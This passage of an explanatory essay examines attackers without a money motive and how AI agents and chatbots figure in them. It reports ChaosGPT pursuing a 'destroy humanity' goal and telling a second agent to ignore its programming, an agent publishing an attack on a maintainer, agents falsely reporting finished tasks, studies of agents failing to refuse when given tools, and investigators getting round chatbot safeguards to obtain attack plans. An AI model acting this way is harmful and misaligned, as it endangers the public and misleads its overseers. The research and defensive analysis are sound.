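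Ćirković thinks totalitarianism, whether as a regime or an ideology, creates a significant share of the people who would destroy everyone. He named the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death. Years later, having lost all hope in humanity, she contacts aliens and invites them to invade the Earth. Ćirković therefore favours resisting totalitarian movements and putting more effort into deradicalisation. He also warns that mass surveillance oppressive enough could produce more of the people it was supposed to catch.

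The idea is humane, but Ćirković's main illustration of it is fictional, and the real cases fit it poorly. Nobody has reported that Bartkus grew up in a dictatorship, and Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, although the cult's own beliefs might count as totalitarian under a loose definition. Ćirković calls for more research on who joins the residual and why.

Bostrom doubts that shrinking the residual would help much. He estimates that halving it would cut the risk from easily available weapons of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. It might be one, ten or thousands, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. If the residual had 8,000 members and half of them changed their minds, that would save civilisation only if the number of attackers needed was between 4,000 and 8,000. On these assumptions,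 the risk falls by about 8%.

This calculation assumes that everyone in the residual can get the weapon. In the early years of a dangerous technology, perhaps only 10,000 specialists could use it, and Bostrom agrees that changing people's motives would be more useful then. If one attacker were enough, and one specialist in a million were willing, there would be a 1% chance that at least one of the specialists was willing, and halving the residual would halve that chance. Once ten million people could use the technology, halving the residual would reduce the chance only from 99.995% to 99.3%.

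## Using AI agents and chatbots for destructive ends

In April 2023 an anonymous user told an AI agent named ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, left it running and posted a video of its progress. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. ChaosGPT achieved almost nothing, but it was an early attempt to get what a lone attacker usually lacks, a skilled helper that doesn't need to share the attacker's beliefs.

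### How ChaosGPT worked

ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free program that turns a language model into an agent by carrying out the action each reply proposes and including the result in the next prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, read and save files, run code and communicate with other agents.

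The user gave the agent a character ("destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI") and five goals: destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, manipulate humanity and become immortal. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* explains that the agent ran in "continuous" mode, so it would keep going until it had finished.

Each turn of the loop produced text under headings, and Futurism quoted the output of the first turn. The "thoughts" were that the model needed to find the most destructive weapons available, and the "reasoning" was that knowing about them would help it plan. The "plan" was to search the web, write an article about the results and work the weapons into a long-term strategy. The "criticism" was that the model would need help from other agents. The program then ran the search and began the next turn.

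The search led to an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. ChaosGPT had no means of getting one, so its later output laid out a plan to first gain power by manipulating people, starting on Twitter and staying within the law. It also started a second GPT-3.5 agent to research weapons, but that agent replied that it stood for peace. ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming, and when that didn't work, went back to searching the web. When Vice wrote about the project, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

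The main agent accepted the goal of destroying humanity, although the same kind of model refused a request for research in another role. Refusal had little to do with the failure, because the main agent never refused. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributed the failure to the agent's inability to make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

### A joke, a demonstration or an attack

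The user stayed anonymous, so their motive has to be inferred from what they did. Someone who gives an agent such a goal as a joke wants to amuse people and expects nothing to happen. Someone staging a demonstration wants to show that a danger exists, and should have limited what the agent could reach. An attacker wants the harm, and might also be expected to supply the agent with money, accounts and stolen passwords, and to try again when it failed.

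ChaosGPT looks like a joke or a demonstration. Its goals resembled a cartoon villain's, the user posted a video of about 25 minutes showing it, and the agent's Twitter account followed only OpenAI's. Publicity doesn't rule out an attack, since swatters also publicize theirs, but swatters choose methods that work. In the extended formula, satisfaction from harm can't have been worth much because the chance of success was practically zero. The user could still have gained recognition and enjoyed watching.

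One member of Auto-GPT's online forum wrote "This is not funny" about the video, but Vice's reporter disagreed. Futurism was worried mostly by the human motives behind the experiment rather than by anything the program had accomplished.

Those motives matter less as agents improve. An agent works from its instructions, and it gets the same five goals whether the person typing them is joking or serious. In 2023 a joke was safe because the agent was incompetent. If an agent can do what it is told, the joke is safe only if the model refuses, its tools are too limited, or the owner is watching and can stop it in time. The man who wrote the Melissa virus may have been in a similar position, if his friends were right about him.

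Jokers could be a larger danger than serious attackers, because there are probably many more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people give an agent a destructive goal for fun and one person does so in earnest. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious damage, the chance that at least one joker causes it is about 10%, compared with 0.01% for the attacker. Persistence might make the attacker a hundred times more dangerous than a joker, but that would only raise the attacker's chance to 1%. The comparison would change if most jokers watched their agents and switched them off at the first sign of trouble, but continuous mode is designed to let agents run without supervision.

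### Later public cases

Two episodes from early 2026 loosely resemble ChaosGPT. In January, an agent called "Evil" posted a manifesto, "Total Purge", on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It read, "The age of humans is a nightmare that we will end now," according to The Express Tribune's *Moltbook*. Moltbook then had about 42,000 posts and 233,000 comments, so the manifesto had a far larger potential audience than ChaosGPT's tweets.

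The manifesto was only a piece of writing, and it isn't clear that an agent wrote it. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz had obtained login details that would let anyone with some technical skill pose as any agent on Moltbook. Tech Brew (2026) noted that much of the site's content seemed to come from people, or from agents that people had prompted. Many messages had identical wording, and some looked like advertising. A person might therefore have written the manifesto as a joke or ordered an agent to write it, or a model might have been imitating the many stories in which machines turn on their makers.

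The other episode harmed a real person, although nobody seems to have asked for that. In February, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a change to an open-source software project, and a volunteer maintainer named Scott rejected it. Fifty-nine hours later, a 1,100-word article attacking him by name appeared online, signed by MJ Rathbun. *When No One Orders It*, an article on the programming site BestHub, says that the agent's operator had given it minimal instructions and described the episode as a "social experiment".

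There is reason to doubt that description. The virus writers Gordon studied also said they were doing research, and one of them admitted to her that this was a lie. But if the operator was telling the truth, someone who didn't want to harm Scott harmed him by starting an agent and leaving it unsupervised.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free program that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. OpenClaw follows the same idea as Auto-GPT but is much more capable. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, it breaks a goal into steps, finds and installs the tools it needs, and tries to fix whatever goes wrong. It asks its owner for help only when it needs a password or payment details. ChaosGPT, by contrast, searched the web again when it hit an obstacle.

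Agents have therefore gained much of the planning ability that ChaosGPT lacked. They have also become useful for hacking. By November 2026, the FBI was reporting that people had used an open-source AI tool to automate break-ins to computer systems, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The remaining item on the 2023 list, surviving and spreading, matters most for agents launched as jokes or demonstrations, because it determines whether an owner who has second thoughts can still stop the agent.

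Current agents also make mistakes that could frustrate an attacker. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies, found that AI agents often reported finishing tasks when they hadn't. For example, agents reported deleting confidential information that anyone with access could still read. An attacker using such an agent might believe an attack had succeeded when it had done nothing. Worse, a joker's agent might report that it had stopped when it was still running.

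### Whether agents refuse destructive tasks

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but for years they mostly tested refusal in conversation. In 2026, several research groups tested whether the training still works when the model can take actions.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta and Saha, 2026) tested 768 requests, some harmful and some harmless, in three versions each, for a total of 2,304 prompts. The first version asked for a reply in text, the second gave the model tools, and the third gave it tools and added wording designed to get round its training. The study checked whether the model used a tool to do any of 20 forbidden things, rather than judging what it wrote. Of the harmful requests that the models refused in the text version, between 10% and 52% led to a forbidden action when the models had tools, even without the added wording.

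The researchers then looked inside five models for the cause. When a model refuses, its internal activity tends to shift in a particular direction, and researchers can artificially push it further in that direction. A strong enough push nearly eliminated the forbidden actions, but it also stopped the models from using tools for harmless tasks or made their answers worse. The researchers concluded that this direction explains only part of the gap. Developers therefore can't make an agent safe just by strengthening refusal, at least not with this method.

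*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) used three existing collections of harmful requests to test models that work with both images and text. On all three collections, every model in the main experiment refused less often when it had tools.

| Models | Failed to refuse without tools | Failed to refuse with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Average of proprietary models | 22.1% | 26.3% |
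| Average of open-weight models | 40.7% | 47.7% |
| AdaReasoner, the smallest open-weight model | 66.3% | 71.2% |

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside its maker's control. The gap between open-weight and proprietary models is much larger than the effect of adding tools, which averaged 5.7 percentage points. An attacker who wanted a compliant agent would gain more from choosing a different model than from giving the same one a browser. If the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, no company could cut off access to it, whereas ChaosGPT depended on OpenAI's servers.

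These percentages can mislead if a test confuses refusing with being unable to help. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two. If a model responds to a harmful request by asking for a tool or saying it would need one, the study doesn't count that as a refusal, because the model hasn't objected to the harm. The study also warns that a model that doesn't object isn't necessarily willing to help. The distinction matters for forecasting because if a model fails only for lack of a tool, someone can give it the tool. ChaosGPT was harmless because it lacked the tools to do harm.

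All these experiments used specific harmful requests, which differ greatly from ChaosGPT's instructions. "Destroy humanity" is easier to recognise as harmful than most requests, so a well-trained model ought to refuse it more reliably. But agents split a goal into small steps, and a model given only one step, such as looking up a weapon in the news, may not recognise it as part of a harmful plan. A fair test of a modern ChaosGPT would run for days and measure both how much of the work the agent completed and whether any step was refused.

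### The GAO's tests

An agent can carry out an attack on a computer network from start to finish. A physical attack still requires a person to buy things, build things and go somewhere, so a joke is unlikely to escalate into a bombing. But chatbots can help with the planning, and there is more evidence about this than about destructive agents.

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, secretly tested four of the most widely used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November, found that each produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards triggered in every test, but the investigators got round them.

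The investigators assigned each chatbot at random to one of two scenarios, an attack with a homemade bomb or an attack on the electrical grid. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a city bomb squad. The chatbots compiled existing information within hours, a task the GAO would have expected to take weeks or months.

The GAO tested each chatbot only once and didn't disclose which one produced which plan, so nobody can use the results to rank them. It also acknowledged that the time needed would vary with the topic and the user's experience. Professional investigators who can ask a bomb squad whether an answer is right have an advantage over most teenagers planning an attack. The companies told the GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests, according to ABC News. Even so, all four attempts succeeded,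 which would be unlikely if the safeguards usually held against a determined user.

Larger tests have also found that chatbots often help, though the rates vary. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN had researchers pose as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Euronews (2026) reported that eight of nine popular chatbots would help, based on more than 700 responses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted the group's head, Imran Ahmed, as writing that a user could go from "a vague impulse to a more detailed, actionable plan" within minutes.

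Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed watchdog, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real cases. DW reported that 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models failed the group's safety test. The first figure counts requests and the second counts models. A model that refuses most requests can still fail the test overall, and an attacker needs only one useful answer.

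### Chatbots in real plots

Tests can't show what attackers actually do with chatbots. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, looked at real cases in ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026). Its researchers analysed twelve violent plots in which AI chatbots had played a part. They concentrated on Europe and North America and on operational use, meaning help with preparing an attack, and set aside the much more common use of AI to make propaganda. (They put the number of such plots since the beginning of 2025 at eleven or more.)

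Twelve plots in nearly two years is a small number. Europol counted 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025 alone, including foiled ones (Cook, 2026, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted about 73 plots and attacks in the United States that year. The definitions differ, but the known AI cases come to only around one in twenty.

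The true share is probably higher. Varga (2026) points out in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* that the usual methods of finding extremists, such as informants and social media monitoring, aren't built to detect private conversations with a chatbot. Investigators tend to learn about these conversations after an arrest or an attack, when they can search the suspect's devices. But ordinary people now ask chatbots about all sorts of things, so some attackers would have used one even if it made no difference to the attack.

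In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) sorted the operational uses in their database into three kinds. Plotters used AI to learn, for instance about explosives or avoiding detection; to refine their tactics through conversation, with the chatbot giving personal advice; and to visualise the attack, for example by making pictures of it. A picture adds little to anyone's ability to carry out an attack, but it may make a fantasy more vivid and satisfying. In the extended formula, that would raise T, the satisfaction of trying.

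On New Year's Day 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded in Las Vegas. HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot* reports that the attacker was a decorated Special Forces soldier who had used ChatGPT. According to ASIS International, he had asked it about explosives and evading the police. With his background, he probably needed less instruction than most people.

The other case is the Finnish 16-year-old who stabbed three girls at his school in May. He spent months refining his manifesto and his plan with a chatbot. Stabbing someone takes no technical knowledge, so the chatbot probably didn't make him more capable. It may have kept him interested in the idea, or helped him write the manifesto he hoped to be remembered by. Cook reports that the boy also asked on social media for someone to save the video of the attack and give it to him when he was released. He evidently expected to survive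 and wanted to enjoy the attack again later.

### Attackers without a cause

The Finnish attack is also the clearest known example of an attacker who used a chatbot and had no apparent political aim. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, listed it as one of five confirmed cases from 2025. The others were the Las Vegas explosion, the Palm Springs bombing, a foiled plot in Singapore and an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers.

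The list is too short to give a reliable proportion, and the ICCT study isn't designed to provide one. It started from plots that count as terrorist or extremist, a category that usually requires a cause, so a school shooter who wanted only attention might have used a chatbot in the same way and never entered the sample. Official figures don't help either, since Europol keeps no statistics on nihilistic violent extremism, partly because definitions differ.

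There is better evidence on how groups with different motives use AI. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) compared jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilistic networks. All four made pictures and videos with AI, but for different purposes. Jihadists preferred images of lions and horsemen. They mostly avoided gore, which might trigger moderation, and human faces, which their religious rules forbid. Supporters of the extreme right made jokey pictures of past attackers dancing or riding a child's bicycle, often labelled with the number of people each had killed. Some received thousands of reactions on TikTok. Crude AI-made memes were also common in the nihilistic communities.

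Pictures like these show recognition seekers who are considering an attack what fame would look like. Making them used to take some skill and patience, but no longer does. AI could therefore make attacks more attractive by increasing R, the recognition an attacker can expect, without teaching anyone how to carry one out. Safeguards against dangerous instructions wouldn't prevent this, because the pictures contain no instructions.

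A chatbot might also encourage an attack directly. The usual example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after telling a chatbot companion about his plan to kill the Queen. In December 2025, GNET still considered this the only confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped radicalise someone towards political violence.

### How much AI adds

Researchers could measure how much uplift AI gives by having one group of people attempt a task with a chatbot and a similar group attempt it with only books and a search engine, then seeing how much better the first group did.

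Neither the GAO's tests nor the ICCT's cases show that any attack depended on AI. The GAO's investigators had no intention of attacking anyone, so their tests show what a chatbot can supply but not what a real attacker would do with it. The plotters in the ICCT study were real, but there is no way to know what they would have done without the chatbot. A plotter who asked ChatGPT a question might otherwise have found the answer on a website, or might have given up.

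The most direct testimony that AI improves attacks comes from people with a conventional aim. The ICCT study recounts that Cambridge University researchers interviewed militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said that AI chatbots had improved their weapons and tactics and that they "use it a lot". Boko Haram already had fighters, money and weapons, so it could use better answers immediately. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model, according to ABC News. A lone teenager has fewer resources than either group and more to learn.

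In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to lower the barriers to planning and propaganda without suddenly transforming terrorism, and notes that AI also strengthens counterterrorism tools. This is a reasonable reading of the cases so far, but it is less informative about attackers who want neither money nor power, because lower barriers may affect them differently.

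The extended formula is only a rough guide, but it implies that a chatbot would help an attacker who wants only to see harm done much more by raising the chance of success than by saving effort. In the earlier example, with a 5% chance of success, effort worth 2 and a risk of punishment worth 6, such an attacker had to value the harm at more than 160. Halving the effort would lower that threshold only to 140, while doubling the chance of success would lower it to 80.

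Thrill seekers are more sensitive to effort. Suppose someone values the excitement of an attempt at 1, doesn't care whether it works and is confident of never being caught. If the effort required falls from 2 to 0.5 on the same scale, the attempt becomes worthwhile. Saving time, the main benefit the GAO found, could therefore tempt people who would otherwise not have made the effort.

Speed may matter even more for people who are angry or in despair. A plan that takes weeks gives them time to calm down or lose interest, and gives a friend or parent a chance to notice. If the planning takes an afternoon, much of that protection disappears. This is a guess about behaviour, and the Finnish boy's case is a reason not to rely on it too heavily, because he had a chatbot that could answer in seconds and still took months.

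Investigators could test whether AI mainly speeds up impulsive attacks by comparing the dates in chatbot logs with the dates of purchases and attacks. If it does, the interval between the first violent question and the attack should be getting shorter, especially among attackers with little technical skill. Such records might exist for the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, in which the attacker had also used AI. A few cases of people who tried and failed before turning to a chatbot would be more informative, because their earlier attempts would show roughly what they could do without it.

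## How the threat model changes when money and power drop out

AI makes attacks cheaper for everyone, but a person who attacks for money still has to make more than they spend. This limits what they do, and defenders have come to rely on those limits. A company can often guess which of its systems a thief would target, and if extortionists take its files, it can expect an offer to sell them back. Neither expectation is reliable when the attacker isn't after money.

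### The economics of hacking for money

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, asked how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would change hacking for profit. They calculated what an attack is worth to a criminal as

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

Criminals have mostly left obscure software alone because a program with 10,000 users has a thousandth as many potential victims as one with 10 million, but attacking it takes more than a thousandth of the work. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, relies on the same threat for every victim because nearly everyone wants their files back, and finding out what else a particular victim might pay for used to take a person's time.

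Language models reduce both costs. Carlini and colleagues used one to read the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54 as vulnerable, but only 19 were, three of them seriously. The run cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. Companies with millions of users pay an average of $501 for a report of a similar flaw, so the researchers concluded that attacking the extensions wasn't yet worth the money.

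The researchers also gave a model the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed American energy company. The model correctly worked out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Searching the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars in 2025, but they expected the price to fall.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that people also attack out of curiosity, for a cause or to disrupt things, but they modelled only a capable criminal group that wants as much money as possible. They chose this group because they considered it the typical case and the one in which language models would soon do the most harm. That was a sensible choice for a paper about money, but it means some of their conclusions don't apply to other attackers.

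### Six assumptions about thieves

A thief needs a profit, so defenders can assume six things about how the thief will behave. The table shows what three other kinds of attacker would probably do instead. A real attacker may fit more than one column.

| A thief | Thrill seeker | Recognition seeker | Person who hates society | Defence that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks targets by value | Picks whatever is open or interesting | Picks what the audience will notice | Picks what many people need, or a symbol | Guarding only what would sell |
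| Keeps the victim able to pay | May ruin the victim by accident | Does whatever impresses people | Wants the damage to last | Planning to buy the data back |
| Has to collect money | Collects nothing | Collects nothing | Collects nothing | Tracing and freezing payments |
| Bargains | Has nothing to ask for | May bargain for show | Wants nothing the victim can offer | Negotiating |
| Avoids attention | Hides from the police, perhaps not from friends | Seeks it | May not care | Expecting the intruder to lie low |
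| Stops when it doesn't pay | Stops when bored | Stops when the audience leaves | May accept ruin | Making attacks unprofitable |

In the Intel paper *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense*, Casey (2015) observed that organised criminals generally take only what they can easily turn into cash, while people who want notoriety ignore anything that wouldn't get them noticed. So a defender can still predict roughly what someone who wants notoriety will attack by asking what would look impressive in a screenshot.

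Targets are harder to predict when they depend on an attacker's private beliefs. Casey recounts that in 2012 a small anarchist group began shooting at scientists who worked for nanotechnology companies because it believed the scientists were developing implants to monitor people's thoughts. The companies had probably prepared to protect their chief executives. Those attackers had a cause, but someone who hates society could choose an equally unexpected victim.

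A recent case from Japan shows what an attack can look like when the attacker isn't trying to keep the victim able to pay. In November 2025 someone cancelled 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, and the operator had to shut down the whole service while it investigated. Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old boy the following July, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026). Police say he used ChatGPT to help write the program used in the attack. He also obtained members' email addresses and nicknames, but the police had found no sign that anyone had misused them, according to 楊's report for a Taiwanese news site, *15歲少年駭入萬代頻道！用ChatGPT攻擊...4.6萬會員遭強制退會* (2026).

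The boy admitted the attack and told police he held no grudge against the company. His motive is therefore unclear, but nothing in the police's account suggests he wanted money. An extortionist would have threatened to cancel the accounts and demanded payment. A company that had planned only for extortion would have had no demand to negotiate, and would have needed a quick way to restore the accounts.

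Collecting money is risky for a thief because investigators can trace or freeze the payment. An attacker who collects nothing avoids that risk. Alan Filion, for example, could have left a payment trail only for the swatting calls that customers ordered.

Bargaining can fail even when an attacker names a price. Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included several juveniles, broke into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies from late 2021 through 2022. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and security experts, found in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) that the group demanded payments but rarely followed up, and soon moved on to other targets. A negotiator who stalled for a better price might have been waiting for someone who had already lost interest.

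Other attackers never had a demand. OASIS lists a type it calls the "sensationalist", who exposes an organisation's secrets only to embarrass it. Activists also embarrass organisations this way, but they usually want the organisation to change its behaviour, so it has something to offer them.

An attacker who seeks attention is easier to notice, but defenders may have less time to react. A spy or a patient thief might spend months inside a network, where defenders could find them, while an attacker who wants an immediate reaction has no reason to wait.

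Much ordinary security relies on the last assumption, that attackers stop when an attack is no longer worth the effort. A better lock sends a burglar to another house. But a thrill seeker may like a harder lock, because some of what the formula for attacking counts as effort is part of the fun. Some of Gordon's virus writers seem to have treated experts' insults as this kind of challenge.

### When attacks become cheap

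Carlini and colleagues expected cheaper models to draw attackers towards obscure software. This applies to thrill seekers too, probably more strongly. Spending $270 to find three serious flaws is a poor investment for an attacker who wants profit, but it is less than many hobbies cost.

Prices have since fallen a lot. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites for about $50. If that figure covers all of them, each cost less than 50 cents. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reported that an amateur had used agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into 14 companies a few months earlier. A bored teenager could afford the same tools, whatever these two hackers wanted.

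AI agents also make some older reassurances out of date. OASIS's scale of attacker skill starts with people who run tools they don't understand, and classes them as unable to launch targeted attacks. An agent can now research the target for them.

Recognition seekers have less reason to attack obscure software, because breaking into a browser extension with 800 users would impress hardly anyone. A thousand break-ins in one night might impress people, though, and cheap agents make that more feasible. For someone who wants to harm society, an obscure program is worth attacking only if something important depends on it.

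The prediction about tailored attacks still applies when the attacker doesn't want money, but the attacks become nastier. A blackmailer uses a model to find the secret that a victim would pay most to keep, and then has a reason not to reveal it. Someone who wants to hurt the victim can publish it. That also takes less work, because the attacker doesn't have to write a ransom note, negotiate or arrange a way to receive the money.

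Carlini and colleagues argued that criminals can tolerate unreliable models. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that wasn't there, the criminal loses only about 10% of the value. The same is true for a thrill seeker who will attack anything, but not for a person with one particular victim in mind, who gets nothing from succeeding against somebody else.

The forecast that criminals would adopt language models as soon as it became profitable doesn't apply to people who attack for fun. Defenders could watch for that point by comparing the price of AI with the price of stolen data, but these attackers don't need to wait for it. They may well have been the first to try the tools, as they were with viruses.

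Defenders can't rely on all their old protections either. Some security programs detect ransomware by the burst of disk changes it causes when it encrypts files. Carlini and colleagues warned that these programs could miss an attacker who quietly copies secrets. They would probably still detect someone wiping files for fun, since that also changes many files at once, but by then some of the damage would be permanent.

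### Colonial Pipeline

Two well-known attacks help test how much motive explains. In the first, in May 2021, a gang called DarkSide tried to extort money from Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down its network in response. The pipeline supplied roughly 45% of the liquid fuels used on the US East Coast, according to Threatpost.

DarkSide then said in a statement, "our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society". Experts took this as a sign that the scheme had gone wrong, according to Insurance Journal's *Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attackers Say They Seek Cash, Not Chaos* (2021). Krebs on Security (2021) quotes more of the statement, in which the gang promised to start checking the companies its partners wanted to attack. It also cites the security firm Flashpoint, which had previously seen DarkSide target "big game", meaning organisations that could afford a large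 ransom.

The profit motive explains both why DarkSide attacked a pipeline company and why it then expressed regret. A pipeline company can pay a large ransom, but cutting off a region's fuel gives the government a reason to pursue the gang. DarkSide had an obvious reason to sound sorry, so its statement is weak evidence that its members cared about society and better evidence that they thought the disruption was bad for business. An attacker who wanted disorder would have counted the shutdown as a success and had no reason to apologise for it.

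But wanting money didn't stop DarkSide from causing the disruption. It didn't offer to be more careful until afterwards, and the shutdown was the company's decision. As in swatting, much of the harm depended on how other people responded. Planners therefore need to prepare for chaos even if they leave out attackers who want it, because attackers who want money can cause it by mistake.

The case also complicates the assumption that thieves avoid attention. Threatpost noted that cybercriminals are usually boastful, which makes sense for extortionists because victims are more likely to pay a gang they have heard of. DarkSide, which had its own public website, wanted attention from its victims but not from the FBI.

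### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya, which someone had hidden in software used by most of Ukraine's financial and government institutions, began encrypting computers. WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018) reports that the British government found the malware posed as ransomware but was mainly meant to disrupt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that its makers hadn't designed it to be reversible, so victims could not recover their data, according to Help Net Security's *UK government officially blames Russia for NotPetya attack*.

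NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine. Heritage Valley, a two-hospital health system in Pennsylvania, went about a week without the computers it used for surgery, heart care and other critical work, and almost a month without its administrative systems. Three victims together lost nearly $1 billion. CyberScoop reports worldwide cost estimates of up to $10 billion.

In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, accusing them of acting "for the strategic benefit of Russia" (U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*). According to DW, the White House had already called NotPetya part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, which is a conventional aim. Yet judged by the six assumptions, NotPetya could have been the work of somebody who hated society. It destroyed data that victims might have paid to recover, leaving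 them nothing to bargain for, and it hit people with no connection to any quarrel.

Investigators had to look beyond NotPetya's lack of a working ransom scheme to tell whether a state or a nihilist was behind it. Its victims were scattered around the world, but the attack started in software chosen because Ukrainian institutions used it, and the British experts saw signs of careful planning and research. Someone who studied only the hospitals in Pennsylvania would have missed both clues.

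Even here the motives may not have been purely strategic. John Demers, then the American assistant attorney general for national security, accused Russia of causing damage for small tactical advantages and "to satisfy fits of spite". He was announcing charges against a rival state, so his wording wasn't neutral, but officials can act out of spite.

### Ranking a bank, a school and a water utility

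Ranking possible targets shows how an attacker's motive affects a defender's priorities. The numbers below are invented. The totals use the simple formula for attacking, with either money or disorder as the reward. Both attackers have the same skill and fear punishment equally, so only the reward differs.

| | Bank | School | Water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 2% | 30% | 10% |
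| Value of the money gained | 1,000 | 20 | 80 |
| Value of the disorder caused | 100 | 40 | 400 |
| Effort | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk of punishment | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total for an attacker after money** | **7** | **3** | **−1** |
| **Total for an attacker after disorder** | **−11** | **9** | **31** |

A thief would choose a bank first and a school second, and would leave a water utility alone because it pays little and a government would pursue the attacker hard. An attacker who wants disorder would choose the water utility first, then the school, and the bank last, because the bank is well defended and locking its customers out for a few days wouldn't cause enough disorder to justify the effort.

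Suppose the government can afford to halve the chance of success at one of the three targets. If it protects the bank, the thief's total there falls from 7 to −3, and the thief switches to the school. If it protects the water utility, the other attacker's total there falls from 31 to 11, which is still higher than the total for the school, so that attacker still chooses the utility. The government would have to cut the chance of success there from 10% to below 4.5% to make the school the attacker's better option.

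Thieves are far more common than people who want disorder, but some targets may mainly attract the
latter. Suppose there are 100 thieves for each person who wants disorder, and all the thieves attack a bank while the other person attacks a water utility. About 99% of attackers want money, but the utility's only attacker wants disorder. Its managers would plan for the wrong attacker if they relied on the overall percentage.

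The ranking depends on the numbers. If shutting down the bank caused more than 2,200 units of disorder, over five times as much as shutting down the water utility, the bank would come first for both attackers. The table gives stealing from the bank and knocking it offline the same chance of success, but knocking it offline may be much easier. A pupil who wants to impress classmates might choose the school over the bank or the water utility, because the classmates are at the school.

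### Why these attackers are often weaker

Attackers who want chaos have weaknesses that professional criminals mostly avoid. Many of them boast. Lapsus$ gave investigators what the Cyber Safety Review Board called "unparalleled transparency" into how it chose targets and organised its attacks. Researchers were able to warn Bucknell University about a swatting call because the caller wanted people to listen in.

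These attackers also tend to have little money or patience. Lapsus$ used no previously unknown software flaws. It tricked employees, bought stolen passwords and took over people's phone numbers to intercept login codes sent by text message. These methods worked on some of the world's best-defended companies, but not all of them. The board found that organisations did better if they had staff log in with an app or a physical token and spotted suspicious account activity quickly. An emergency plan also helped, as did a separate way for staff to talk that the intruders couldn't monitor.

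All of those measures also work against thieves, which is encouraging for organisations with small budgets. Much of what they already do to stop attackers who want money will also protect them from attackers who want chaos. But AI agents can supply some of the persistence that impatient attackers lack, since a teenager who gets bored after an evening can leave an agent working overnight.

Mixed motives can also help defenders. An attacker who wants fame and a little money has to collect the money, which gives investigators a payment to trace. Not every young hacker is in it for fun. In October 2026, police broke up KillSec, a ransomware gang linked to around 1,000 suspected attacks, according to Lacsina's *Police dismantle ransomware gang allegedly run by a 16-year-old*. The gang's alleged leader was 16, a year older than the boy arrested over the anime accounts.

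### Whether to model motive at all

Some planners prefer to leave motive out of threat models, arguing that nobody can observe or test it the way they can skills, tools and weak points.

Lapsus$ shows how hard it can be to establish an attacker's motive. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the group acted at various times for notoriety, money or amusement. Unit 42, a team of security researchers who had helped some of its victims, thought the goal was most often notoriety and noted that the group never used ransomware. But *Who is Lapsus$?*, an article from ISACA, an association of technology professionals, describes the group as "solely motivated by financial gain". If experts can't agree on the motives of a group that talked so openly, they will probably do worse with one that stays quiet.

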